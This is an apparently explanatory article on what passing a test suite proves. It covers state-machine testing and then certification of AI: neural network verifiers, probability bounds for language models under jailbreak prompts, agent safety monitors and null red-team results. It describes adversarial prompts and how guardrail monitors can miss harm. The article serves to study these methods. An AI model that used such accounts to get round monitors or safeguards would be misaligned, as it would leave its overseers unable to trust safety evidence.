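| complete, for I/O equivalence | 5 | 3 | I/O equivalence, and so the requirement | a departure from the model |
| complete, for the requirement, before cutting | 39 | 6 | the requirement | a violation |
| complete, for the requirement, after cutting | 16 | 6 | the requirement | a violation |

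The 16 tests contain 81 inputs in total, compared with 12 for the exhaustive suite. One of the tests, baabaa, catches the counterexample because it begins with baab. The two faulty copies of M with harmless outputs pass all 16 tests because they meet the requirement.

Checking part of the model's behaviour takes more tests than checking all of it. A strict oracle can use every output to work out which state the system is in. An oracle that tolerates deviations loses much of this information, so the tests have to cover longer sequences.

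### The price of a conclusive failure

The general upper limits differ much more than the numbers in this small example. For k inputs, the exhaustive strategy needs at most n<sup>2</sup> × k<sup>m − n + 1</sup> tests, while the limit for the complete strategy is n × k<sup>mn − n + 1</sup>. In the second formula, n is the number of states in the minimal version of M1′. The exhaustive strategy is exponential only in m − n, the number of extra states. The complete strategy is exponential in roughly the product of the two state numbers. (Huang and Peleska's discussion gives this product as m(n − 1), but the exponent in their formula equals n(m − 1) + 1.)

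If there are three inputs, and the model, the minimal M1′ and the system each have five states, the limit is 75 tests for the exhaustive strategy and about 52 billion for the complete one.

Huang and Peleska note that state counting usually needs many fewer tests than the upper limit. But for some requirements, every complete suite has to be enormous. The aircraft cabin signs are an example. A controller that always keeps the seat belt signs on and the "return to seat" signs off meets requirement R1, which demands this combination only when the cabin loses pressure. This controller must therefore pass every complete suite.

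A faulty controller could work like a combination lock. Its signs also stay the same until it receives one particular sequence of 23 inputs. If the cabin then loses pressure, the controller turns the seat belt signs off. It needs 24 states to track how much of the sequence it has received, as many as the reference model has.

The two controllers give identical outputs until a test contains the whole combination followed by a loss of pressure. With nine possible inputs, there are 9<sup>23</sup> combinations (about 9 × 10<sup>21</sup>). Any of them could be the trigger, so a complete suite has to try them all. At a million inputs per second, this would take about 280 million years.

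The exhaustive suite for R1 needs only 193 tests because it can fail both controllers. In normal flight, the "return to seat" signs should light when the pilot turns the switch on, but both controllers leave them off. The strict oracle rejects both the harmless controller and the dangerous one, so the tester does not find out which one is in the aircraft.

### When a false alarm is costly

Huang and Peleska prefer the exhaustive strategy for practical use. They expect testers will usually want to know about other departures from the model anyway. They also think saving tests matters more than avoiding the work of finding out whether a failure concerns the requirement. Krafczyk and Peleska made the same choice for properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. They depart from the standard approach, which checks only for violations of the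 property, and call the discovery of other faults a "welcome side effect".

This preference makes sense if the developers intend to correct every departure from the model. They have to investigate each failure anyway, and they can test the system again after repairing it. Part of the diagnosis also takes little effort, because a program can look up the model's state and the allowed outputs at every step. But the look-up can only confirm a violation. If it finds no forbidden output, the tester has to run more tests or look inside the system to determine whether it violates the requirement.

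The argument is weaker if the departure from the reference model is permanent. Suppose a supplier's train monitor triggers the emergency brakes where the reference model triggers the service brakes. The requirement permits this, but the monitor will fail the strict suite every time. If a certification process accepts only a pass, the supplier has to change a harmless design or find another way to prove it is safe.

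Sometimes the tester can solve the problem by amending the reference model. For the copy of M that outputs 1 for b in q0, the tester can change the model to expect that output. The same four tests still satisfy the coverage and separation conditions of the exhaustive strategy, and the outputs from the failed run match the amended model on every test. The old results therefore prove that the system meets the requirement, given the limit of three states, and the tester doesn't have to rerun any tests.

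It is harder to show that the copy that outputs 0 for a in q0 meets the requirement. If the tester changes the model to output this 0, states q0 and q2 behave identically and merge, leaving two states. The system may still have three, so the tester needs a larger suite that allows for an extra state. The old results are not enough, because another three-state machine can produce the same outputs on all four tests but give a forbidden 1 at the end of bbbb.

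Huang and Peleska's 2026 learning method makes such amendments systematically, using each failed test to correct the model rather than reject the system. Once the model is I/O equivalent to the system, a model checker's finding that the model satisfies or violates the requirement also holds for the system.

Even with learning, a conclusive answer still takes many tests in the hardest cases, because the number of tests depends on the gap between the number of states in the learned model and the limit set for the system. If a cabin controller behaves much like the 24-state reference model, the learner can identify most of its states early from its outputs, and the gap is small. If the controller always shows the same signs, the learned model has only one state. With a limit of 24, the learner must still rule out every possible combination lock.

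## What must be assumed before a pass counts as proof?

The four tests aab, abb, bab and bba certify the three-state example only if the system has at most three states. The tests cannot check this limit, because a larger machine can behave like the model throughout the tests and differ from it afterwards.

### A fault that comes after the last test

The machine below copies the reference model M for three inputs and then outputs 1 forever.

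| State | Reached by | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | no input | output 1, go to u1 | output 2, go to u2 |
| u1 | a | output 0, go to u3 | output 2, go to u4 |
| u2 | b | output 0, go to u4 | output 0, go to u5 |
| u3 | aa | output 0, go to u6 | output 2, go to u6 |
| u4 | ab or ba | output 0, go to u6 | output 0, go to u6 |
| u5 | bb | output 1, go to u6 | output 2, go to u6 |
| u6 | three or more inputs | output 1, stay in u6 | output 1, stay in u6 |

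The machine needs seven states because it must track both the number of inputs so far and the state the model would be in. It passes the four tests and would pass any other test of up to three inputs. But the inputs aab take the model to q1, where the requirement allows only 0 or 2 in response to b, and the machine outputs 1 instead.

One extra state is enough to hide a simpler fault. Suppose a system behaves like M, except that aa leads to a fourth state, which responds to b as q2 does but responds to a with a forbidden 2. None of the four tests contains aaa, so the system passes.

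A tester who raises the limit on the number of states, m, to seven will catch both machines. For this model, the number of tests is at most 3<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>m − 2</sup>, which doubles with each added state, from 18 for m = 3 to 288 for m = 7. The tests for m = 7 need at most nine inputs each, so a machine that copies M for nine inputs before failing can pass them all. That machine has 25 states, and for m = 25 the upper limit is about 75 million tests.

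*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite test suite, one can construct a machine that matches the model on every test but is not equivalent to it. A tester therefore has to choose a fault domain, the set of possible implementations that the guarantee covers, and needs some reason other than the test results to believe that the system belongs to it.

### Why a small limit on states is hard to defend

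The usual fault domain consists of all machines with at most m states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) argues that a black-box tester typically has no sensible way to justify a small m. Each true-or-false variable a programmer adds can double the number of states.

For example, suppose a faulty version of the aircraft cabin controller remembers whether the cabin has ever lost pressure and behaves differently afterwards. The reference model has 24 states. The cabin has normal pressure in 12 of them, and this memory splits each of those in two, which gives 36 states. The suite for requirement R1 (the correct signs whenever the cabin loses pressure) grew ninefold with each of the first two extra states. If that growth continued, allowing for all 12 extra states would take about 54 trillion tests.

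Researchers have known about this growth from the beginning. Moore described combination-lock machines in 1956, and in 1964 Hennie called for methods that would remain practical when a fault adds many states. Vasilevskii and Chow later showed independently that the number of tests grows polynomially with the size of the model, but only if the number of extra states stays fixed.

### Limiting distance instead of number

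Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on how far they are from the states reached by chosen access sequences. The tester chooses a set A of these sequences, typically a state cover of the model, and a small number k. The new fault domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence in A followed by at most k inputs.

The cabin controller that remembers a loss of pressure fits this domain with k = 1. The access sequences already reach the 12 low-pressure states and the 12 states in which the cabin has never lost pressure. One more input, regaining pressure, leads from the low-pressure states to the 12 extra states. When the access sequences are the empty sequence, a and b, the four-state machine above also fits with k = 1, but the seven-state machine needs k = 2 because reaching u6 takes two more inputs after a or b.

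These domains can contain very large machines. For the cabin controller, k = 1 allows up to 217 states. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of an internet server model with 55 states and 13 inputs, for which k = 2 allows up to 9,309 states.

A suite is k-A-complete if it detects every machine in this domain that is not equivalent to the model, and also every machine, however many states it has, in which two different access sequences lead to equivalent states. If A has one sequence for each of the model's n states, a k-A-complete suite also gives the traditional guarantee for machines with up to n + k states.

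Two standard methods for proving I/O equivalence, Wp and HSI, already produce k-A-complete suites, so their users get the wider guarantee without running more tests. This also holds for several special cases of these methods, including Chow and Vasilevskii's W-method. The H, SPY and SPYH methods do not always produce such suites.

The difference is in which sequences the tests compare. HSI assigns each state of the model a fixed set of input sequences, chosen so that the sets for any two states share a sequence that separates those two states. After each sequence it covers, the suite applies the set for the state the model has reached. The tests therefore separate any two covered sequences that lead to different states of the model.

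The H-method needs fewer tests because it makes fewer comparisons. It compares each extended sequence with the access sequences and with its own prefixes, but not necessarily with sequences that branch off elsewhere. These comparisons are enough if the system has at most m states, because two of the m + 1 sequences in the proof must then lead to the same state. A machine in the new domain can have far more than m states, so the proof no longer works.

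Vaandrager and Melse give a counterexample with a two-state model and the inputs a, b and c. An H-method suite that allows for one extra state never separates cb from ac, although they lead to different states of the model. A faulty machine within k = 1 passes the suite, but the sequence cbc reveals the fault.

### What this means for requirement suites

Huang and Peleska build their requirement suites on the H-method. Neither they nor Vaandrager and Melse say whether these suites keep their guarantee in the new domain, but the published theorems still allow some conclusions.

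If the tester allows for no extra states and k = 0, every state of the system is at the end of an access sequence. The system therefore has no more states than the model, and the original theorem still applies.

For larger k, the answer depends on the requirement. The strictest requirement, which allows only the model's own outputs, amounts to I/O equivalence. The suite must then meet the same conditions as in the H-method, so the counterexample applies and a pass no longer proves the requirement.

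The guarantee still holds for R1, because R1 requires the same output after a loss of pressure in every state. Suppose every state of the controller can be reached by an access sequence followed by at most one input. The suite that allows for one extra state applies every pair of inputs after each access sequence, so it reaches all these states and tests a loss of pressure in each. If the controller passes, it meets R1. Passing the 1,737 tests therefore proves that even the 36-state controller meets R1, whereas the traditional limit would have required trillions of tests.

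This argument does not work for R2. When the pilot moves the switch to "on", R2 requires both signs in normal flight but only the seat belt signs if the cabin has lost pressure. The tests would have to establish which situation the controller is responding to, and the published results do not settle whether they do so in the new domain. A cautious tester could instead use an HSI suite for I/O equivalence, since an equivalent controller meets every requirement, or could check the existing suite with an algorithm by Vaandrager and Melse, whose running time grows with the square of the number of distinct test prefixes. The condition it checks is sufficient for completeness but not necessary, so a suite that fails the check may still be complete.

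The tester must also assume that the system lies within the new domain. A controller that fails when a counter overflows after 1,000 inputs lies outside it for any practical k. A suite can also be complete for one set of access sequences and incomplete for another. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often faulty versions of real systems fall within the domain for a small k. They cite experiments by Hübner, Huang and Peleska with a speed monitor and an airbag controller, in which W and Wp suites found significantly more faults than random testing, even among faults outside the traditional domain. A pass still has some value when the assumption is wrong, but it no longer counts as proof.

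*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends a similar domain to a more general class of automata.

### Determinism and reset

The proof combines outputs from separate tests. If the same input produces output 0 after one access sequence and output 2 after another, the tester concludes that the two sequences lead to different states. This conclusion is valid only if the system starts every test in the same state and always responds in the same way to the same sequence of inputs.

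Suppose a copy of M usually works but, 1% of the time at random, outputs a forbidden 1 when it receives b in q1. The four tests try this input in q1 three times, so the probability that the system passes all four is 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 97%.

Repeating the tests helps only with a further assumption. *Testing for Refinement in CSP* (Cavalcanti and Gaudel, 2007) discusses the "complete testing assumption", under which some known number of repetitions is certain to reveal every possible behaviour. Its example is a program that reads the system clock and reports whether the time is even or odd. The program looks nondeterministic to a tester who cannot see the clock, but someone who knows how fast the program and the clock run may be able to show that 60 runs within a minute must produce both answers. If the choice is completely arbitrary, no number of repetitions is certain to be enough.

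A reset must restore everything that can influence later outputs. If it clears the display but leaves an old error flag in memory, the next test starts in the wrong state. A correct system might then fail, or a faulty one might pass because the test never triggered the transition it was meant to check.

### The model and the requirement

A test suite compares the system with the reference model, so a pass does not show that the model describes what people want. For example, if engineers generated the cabin controller's code from its published table, the code would reproduce the table's apparent misprint and still pass every suite generated from that table.

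The requirement can also be narrower than its readers assume. R1 concerns only the output at the moment the cabin loses pressure. A controller would satisfy R1 even if it turned the seat belt signs off at the next input, while the pressure was still low. R2 rules this out by requiring the signs to stay on until the danger has passed.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports a similar gap in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped loop over a fixed point. One simulated aircraft flew a correctly shaped loop 8.5 nautical miles from the point and never crossed it. A dedicated test suite passed throughout because it checked the order of the loop's legs but not the aircraft's position.

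### Expected outputs from an independent source

Even a well-chosen requirement is useless if the oracle takes its expected value from the code under test. A fault can then change both the actual and the expected value, so they still agree.

Canedo found this problem in another test of the holding pattern. The test measured the pattern's width, which should be twice the aircraft's turning radius, and allowed an error of 6%. Canedo deliberately introduced a fault that lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots. The turning radius varies with the square of the speed, so the pattern became 24% narrower. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's turning-radius function with the same wrong speed.

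To measure the effect, Canedo ran the tests on deliberately altered copies of the program, called mutants. With the simulator unchanged, one oracle caught 8 more of 46 mutants when it was based on published flight procedures instead of the simulator's own values. Canedo also made a sound oracle for another function depend on the code under test, and it then missed 4 of 19 mutants that it had previously caught. These figures come from one system, whose developer also wrote the tests.

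The same dependence can arise with a reference model. If engineers derive the model from the finished code, the code will agree with it, mistakes included. Learned models can still be useful, but the requirements that a model checker applies to them must come from a source other than the code, such as a hazard analysis or a published procedure.

### Using the source code to support the assumptions

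The objection to a small limit on states applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers of safety-critical software must make the source code available for analysis. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can then count the control states and check the program's branch conditions.

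Their example is a controller that makes a driverless freight train accelerate, coast or brake. The model has six states and groups the possible inputs into 28 classes. If static analysis shows that the code also has only six states, the H-method needs about 600 tests, none longer than four inputs. Without that evidence, the tester would have to allow for extra states, and each one would multiply the upper limit on the number of tests by 28.

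The proof then depends on the static analysis as well as the tests. If the analysis misses a variable and undercounts the states, the theorem does not apply.

Eder and colleagues recommend such suites for individual software modules but not for whole systems. Some of the tests are physically implausible, such as one in which the train appears close to its destination without having approached it. These tests are useful for checking the module's logic, but engineers still need separate tests of the complete train with its sensors, brakes and hardware. According to Eder and colleagues, the rules for avionics software require developers to trace each requirement to the parts of the model and code that implement it and to the tests that check it, so showing that the code is equivalent to a reviewed model does not satisfy them.

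Source code also matters when inputs are numbers. Huang and Peleska's 2026 method for symbolic finite state machines tests only a few representative inputs. In their example, four inputs represent all whole numbers. If the system contained an unlisted condition such as "the input is exactly 1,000", none of the four would trigger it, and the system could pass while giving a dangerous output at 1,000.

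The guarantee for infinite input ranges therefore needs its own assumptions, in addition to those for ordinary finite state machines:

- The tester's list of conditions and output formulas must be enough to describe the system's behaviour, although the code itself need not use them.
- Conditions and output formulas may depend only on the current input and the machine's state, not on stored numbers or earlier inputs.
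- If a program called a solver chooses the representative inputs, it must always finish and give correct answers.

The ban on stored numbers excludes many ordinary calculations. For example, the method does not cover the module in the freight train's software that calculates the current speed from the previous speed and position. It can cover the module that decides whether to brake, because that module receives the speed as an input.

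The method can also need a large number of inputs. Six conditions and five output formulas could require up to 210 representative inputs, although four are enough in the example. Learning a model with the method requires a representative input for every combination of branching conditions that can occur together. Three conditions give eight combinations in Huang and Peleska's example, but 20 could give more than a million.

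## Can AI models be certified with the same one-sided guarantee?

Passing one of Huang and Peleska's test suites proves that a system meets a requirement only if the tester has a full reference model and a justified limit on the number of states in the system, and the system behaves deterministically and can be reliably reset. Language models don't meet the first three conditions, and agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account, don't meet any of the four. Verifiers can still certify smaller neural networks because they analyse a network's weights as well as its outputs. For language models, most of the available guarantees are about how likely a bad output is.

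### Where the assumptions break down

A reference model must supply the expected output for every input sequence. Engineers can write one for cabin signs, but nobody can write one for a chatbot, because many different answers to the same question are acceptable. A tester can still forbid certain outputs, such as instructions for building a weapon. But Huang and Peleska showed with a counterexample that their small suites lose their guarantee when the oracle checks only for forbidden outputs.

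*Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, so the number of states is limited. The context is the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model takes into account, and each possible context is one state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> states. The tokens are also the inputs, so allowing for one extra state multiplies the upper limit on the number of tests by 100,000. Vaandrager and Melse limit the distance to the states instead, but this doesn't help much here because a state that depends on the whole context can be 1,000 inputs away.

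Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer in one test and a harmful one in the next. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) makes tests repeatable by mocking, which replaces the model's responses with prepared ones. This helps developers find faults in the code around the model, but a passed test gives no information about what the model itself would have written.

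Testers can easily reset a chatbot by starting a new conversation, but doing so with an agent doesn't unsend an email or restore a file the agent deleted. Testers can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its environment, and wipe it after each test. The results then apply to the real environment only if the agent behaves the same way there.

### State machines learned from agents

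Some researchers have nevertheless applied model-based testing and automata learning to agents. They usually derive the state machine from records of what the agent did, since there is no specification to use instead.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) presents a tool that builds a graph of an agent's workflow from such records. The tool visits every location in the graph and prompts a language model to write a test for the limit or recovery behaviour observed there. The evaluation measures how many behaviours on a documented list the tests cover. Good coverage makes faults easier to find, but the agent may have behaviours that are in neither the graph nor the list.

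*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state machines from examples of agents' behaviour and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. If a move is missing from such a machine, the agent may be unable to make it, or may not have made it yet. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) describes the same limit for automata learning in general. Without a fault domain, a learned model that is checked by testing is certain to match the system only on the input sequences tried.

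*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave a burning stove unattended for more than 10 minutes. Experts choose a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and each combination of answers becomes a state, which keeps the number of states manageable. The probabilities of moving between states come from recorded runs. For example, 184 recorded moves began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%. While the robot works, a monitor calculates the probability that it will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

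The guarantee limits how far the learned probabilities are likely to be from the true ones, so it concerns the model's accuracy rather than the robot's safety. It also depends on the experts' choice of facts, because the robot may act differently in two situations that the model treats as the same state. In tests on household tasks, prompting the agent again when the monitor raised an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of task completion. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The monitor still missed some unsafe behaviour.

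*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no other study of probabilistic safety among those it included. It recommends stating requirements for agents as probabilities, for example that an agent accesses data without authentication less than 1% of the time. Such a requirement is easier to meet and test than a total ban, but it permits some violations.

### Certificates for neural networks

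The closest counterpart to an exhaustive test suite is a sound but incomplete verifier. If it certifies that a model meets a requirement, the model does meet it, but a result of "unknown" leaves open whether it does. The requirement is often robustness. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues define a classifier as robust at an input if no change to that input, up to a stated size, alters the classifier's answer. An image can be changed in infinitely many such ways, so a tester cannot try them all.

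A network with one input shows how a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs, and why it sometimes fails. ReLU is a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the network computes

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that y is positive. The two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of x, so y is never below 0.5 and the requirement holds.

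Interval arithmetic calculates a range for each term separately and then combines the ranges. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes it as the incomplete method that needs the least computation.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Calculated range of y | Is y positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | unknown |
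| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | certified |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | certified |

In the first row, the lower bound of −0.5 could be reached only if both ReLU terms equaled 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Splitting the range at 0 removes this impossible combination, and the two halves together certify the requirement.

Splitting can make a verifier complete because each ReLU has only two modes: it outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once the splits fix the mode of every ReLU, the network is linear on each piece, so the verifier can compute its exact minimum there. The verifier then either certifies every piece or finds an input that violates the requirement. If the requirement in this example were that y exceeds 0.6, the piece from 0 to 1 would contain the counterexample x = 1, where y is 0.5.

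Verification can be slow because there may be many pieces to check. If the modes of n ReLUs are still undetermined, they can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is over a billion for n = 30. Practical verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a piece only if its bounds are too loose to settle the question, but De Palma notes that the worst-case running time is still exponential in network size. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

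A failed run of an exhaustive suite reveals a real difference from the reference model, even if a harmless one, whereas an "unknown" may only mean that the verifier's bounds are too loose. For example, developers can make a network resist attacks by training it on adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause errors. According to De Palma, verifiers cannot certify such networks in a reasonable time. Other training methods produce networks that are easier to certify but perform worse on ordinary inputs.

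If a small change to an image alters the network's answer, the changed image is an adversarial input and proves that the network is not robust at the original image. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on both versions. Failing to find an adversarial input does not prove that the network is robust there.

Even a valid certificate covers only the stated requirement. Brau and colleagues stress that a robustness certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of that image.

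### Certifiers that are wrong

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that issued it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found serious flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues.

Both certifiers use Lipschitz bounds, which are upper limits on how quickly a network's outputs can change as its input changes. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and chooses the highest. If the winning score leads by 6 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than 0.6 can alter the answer. If the certifier wrongly calculates the limit as 0.01 points instead of 10, it will certify the answer against any change smaller than 600.

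Tobler and colleagues produced this kind of error in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. These changes cancelled out, so the network was no more robust than before, but a bug made the certifier calculate a far smaller Lipschitz bound. The certifier reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, for changes to an image of up to 1.58 units. The researchers then found adversarial inputs within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified, so at least 86% of its certificates were false.

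A second bug made the certifier approve any output in which all the scores were equal, however large the permitted change. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for an input that produces such an output. A third bug, a rounding error, could reduce the Lipschitz bound to zero for networks with very small weights. The method for computing the bound was also unsafe, because it approached the true bound from below and could stop too early.

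Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches the bound from above, and they proved their code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. They tested it on a different digit network, trained for robustness, with changes of up to 0.3 units. The new certifier approved 95.74% of the 10,000 images, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the old one. They also attacked the network, which sorts the images into three groups:

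| Result | Images | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| certified | 9,574 | the answer is robust |
| successfully attacked | about 254 | the answer is not robust |
| neither | about 172 | nothing |

Using both methods leaves fewer than 2% of the images undecided. The results are much weaker for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network classified 57.7% of those images correctly, and only 35.95% were both correct and certified.

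The new certifier's proof still assumes several standard mathematical facts, and some rounding issues remain. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants, which would exclude even the one-input example above because it includes a constant of 1.5.

The mathematics behind a certifier can also be wrong. Experts usually check it by hand. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automated the check for a widely used class of certifiers and for networks of any architecture. Their tool checks a description of the certifier's rules, so it can catch a false rule but not a bug in the software that applies them.

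### Probability bounds for language models

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) explains why these verifiers do not transfer to modern language models. The verifiers cannot handle such large networks, their bounds become too loose, and they need weights that many companies keep secret. Attackers can also almost always find some prompt that makes a model misbehave, so a claim that the model behaves well on every prompt would usually be false. *Lumos* therefore certifies how often a model behaves well on prompts drawn from a chosen distribution.

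*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also provides bounds for single prompts, and *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) provides them for a model combined with a safety filter.

| Work | What it bounds | Prompts covered | What scores the outputs | Conclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | the probability of a harmful output, from below | one fixed prompt | in most experiments, a list of forbidden words | the probability is at least the bound |
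| Chaudhary and colleagues | the probability of a desirable output, from both sides | random prompts from a distribution that the user defines | a check chosen for each requirement | the probability lies above or below the required level, at a stated confidence |
| Kang and colleagues | the average risk score, from above | prompts from the same distribution as the calibration sample | a guardrail model, trained to recognise unsafe text | the average score is at most the bound, at a stated confidence |

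Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that response. Their program searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. If it counts each branch only once, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search is. The published pseudocode doesn't remove a branch after counting it, so a literal implementation could count some harmful text twice. This may only be an omission in the write-up.

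In one experiment, a small Llama model received a request for dangerous chemical information. The search proved that the probability of a response with a forbidden word was at least 4.25 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or about one in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no such response, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.2%. The search therefore refutes the claim that the model never produces a forbidden word, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is closer to one in two million responses or one in twenty.

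For another model, Phi-4, one proven lower bound was 3.59 × 10<sup>−34</sup>. That also disproves a claim of "never", though no user would see a response that rare. With less random sampling, the bound was zero, which means only that the search found nothing. All these figures apply to one prompt and one choice of sampling settings. A forbidden word can also appear in a response that gives no useful help.

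*BEAVER* (2025) presents a method that can prove either a pass or a fail for a single prompt. It starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability that the output meets a requirement. Each acceptable output it finds raises the lower bound by that output's probability, and each unacceptable one lowers the upper bound in the same way. If it has found acceptable outputs with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with a total of 10%, the true probability of an acceptable output is between 70% and 90%. This proves that the model meets a minimum of 60% and fails a minimum of 95%, but leaves a minimum of 80% undecided. More computing time can narrow the gap between the bounds as far as the user wants.

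Chaudhary and colleagues extend such results from single prompts to distributions of prompts. With Lumos, users write a program that generates random prompts from a graph. For example, the points in the graph can be harmful questions, with lines connecting questions of similar meaning, so that a random path forms a conversation. Lumos tests the model on a sample of prompts and calculates a confidence interval for the whole distribution.

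The published results are mostly failures. Qwen-VL, a model that processes images and text, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain. Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts, at 95% confidence. For the email test, Lumos used BEAVER to cover the model's possible responses to each sampled prompt. A high enough lower bound on safe behaviour could also show that a model meets a requirement. Whether a model passes or fails, the result applies only to the distribution the user specified.

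Kang and colleagues try to show that their system passes. The system generates a response one claim at a time, and if a guardrail model flags a claim as unsafe, the system goes back and generates another. A separate calibration step then calculates an upper bound on the average risk score. The proof establishes this bound only for the average, although the theorem's notation could suggest that it holds for each response.

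They tested Llama models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text designed to break the models' safeguards. Every tested configuration stayed below the maximum average risk they set, 0.10. But an average of 0.10 could mean that one response in ten is certainly unsafe. A configuration that fails to earn a certificate may still have an acceptable true risk, because the sample may have been too small to show it.

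The main experiments used the same guardrail model to filter the responses and to score them. If the model misses some kind of harm, it lets the harmful response through and also scores it as safe. Canedo found the same kind of dependence in the air traffic simulator's tests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guardrail model, and that new kinds of prompts after deployment could invalidate the certificate.

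Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured how badly a change of data can affect certificates based on similar statistics. The models performed tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions, and could decline to answer when a confidence score was too low. Kotte set the threshold for answering on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among the answers given exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

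Recalibrating on the new data can restore the guarantee, but the model must then decline to answer some inputs. If a model errs on 24% of inputs and the target is 10% of those it answers, Kotte proves that it must decline at least 15.6% of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, even a filter that removed only errors would have to remove about 156 of the 240, leaving 84 among the remaining 844 answers.

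## What does an unsuccessful red-team attempt show?

If a red team finds no harmful behaviour, that is evidence that such behaviour is rare under the test conditions, but it does not prove that the model is safe. The evidence is stronger if the team made many independent attempts and if those attempts were likely to expose an unsafe model.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

Suppose each prompt has the same probability p of producing a harmful output, independently of the others. The probability that n prompts all produce harmless outputs is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

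If p is 1%, 100 prompts will all produce harmless outputs about 37% of the time, so a null result from 100 prompts is weak evidence against that rate. With 299 prompts, the probability falls just below 5%, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Rejecting a rate of 0.1% at the same threshold takes 2,995 prompts.

Testers can also fix the number of prompts and solve for the rate. If all n outputs are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, and gets an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Statisticians often approximate this bound as 3/n, which they call the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is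 small.

The bound means that a model with a rate above 0.57% would pass the test without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the tested model's rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass without a failure 59% of the time, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that is never harmful.

The calculation also assumes that the oracle detects every harmful output. If it misses a fifth of them, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 0.57% to 0.72%.

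### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers faced the limits of this arithmetic long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would need an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

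Requirements of this kind are not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years. Similarly, if users send an AI model a billion prompts, a harm rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 harmful outputs.

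Copying a language model is easier than copying a flight computer, so testers can run many prompts at once. But a bound of one in a billion would take about three billion harmless outputs, and the oracle would have to judge each one. Butler and Finelli point out that even for conventional software, testing an input often takes much longer than running the program on it, because someone has to determine whether the answer is correct.

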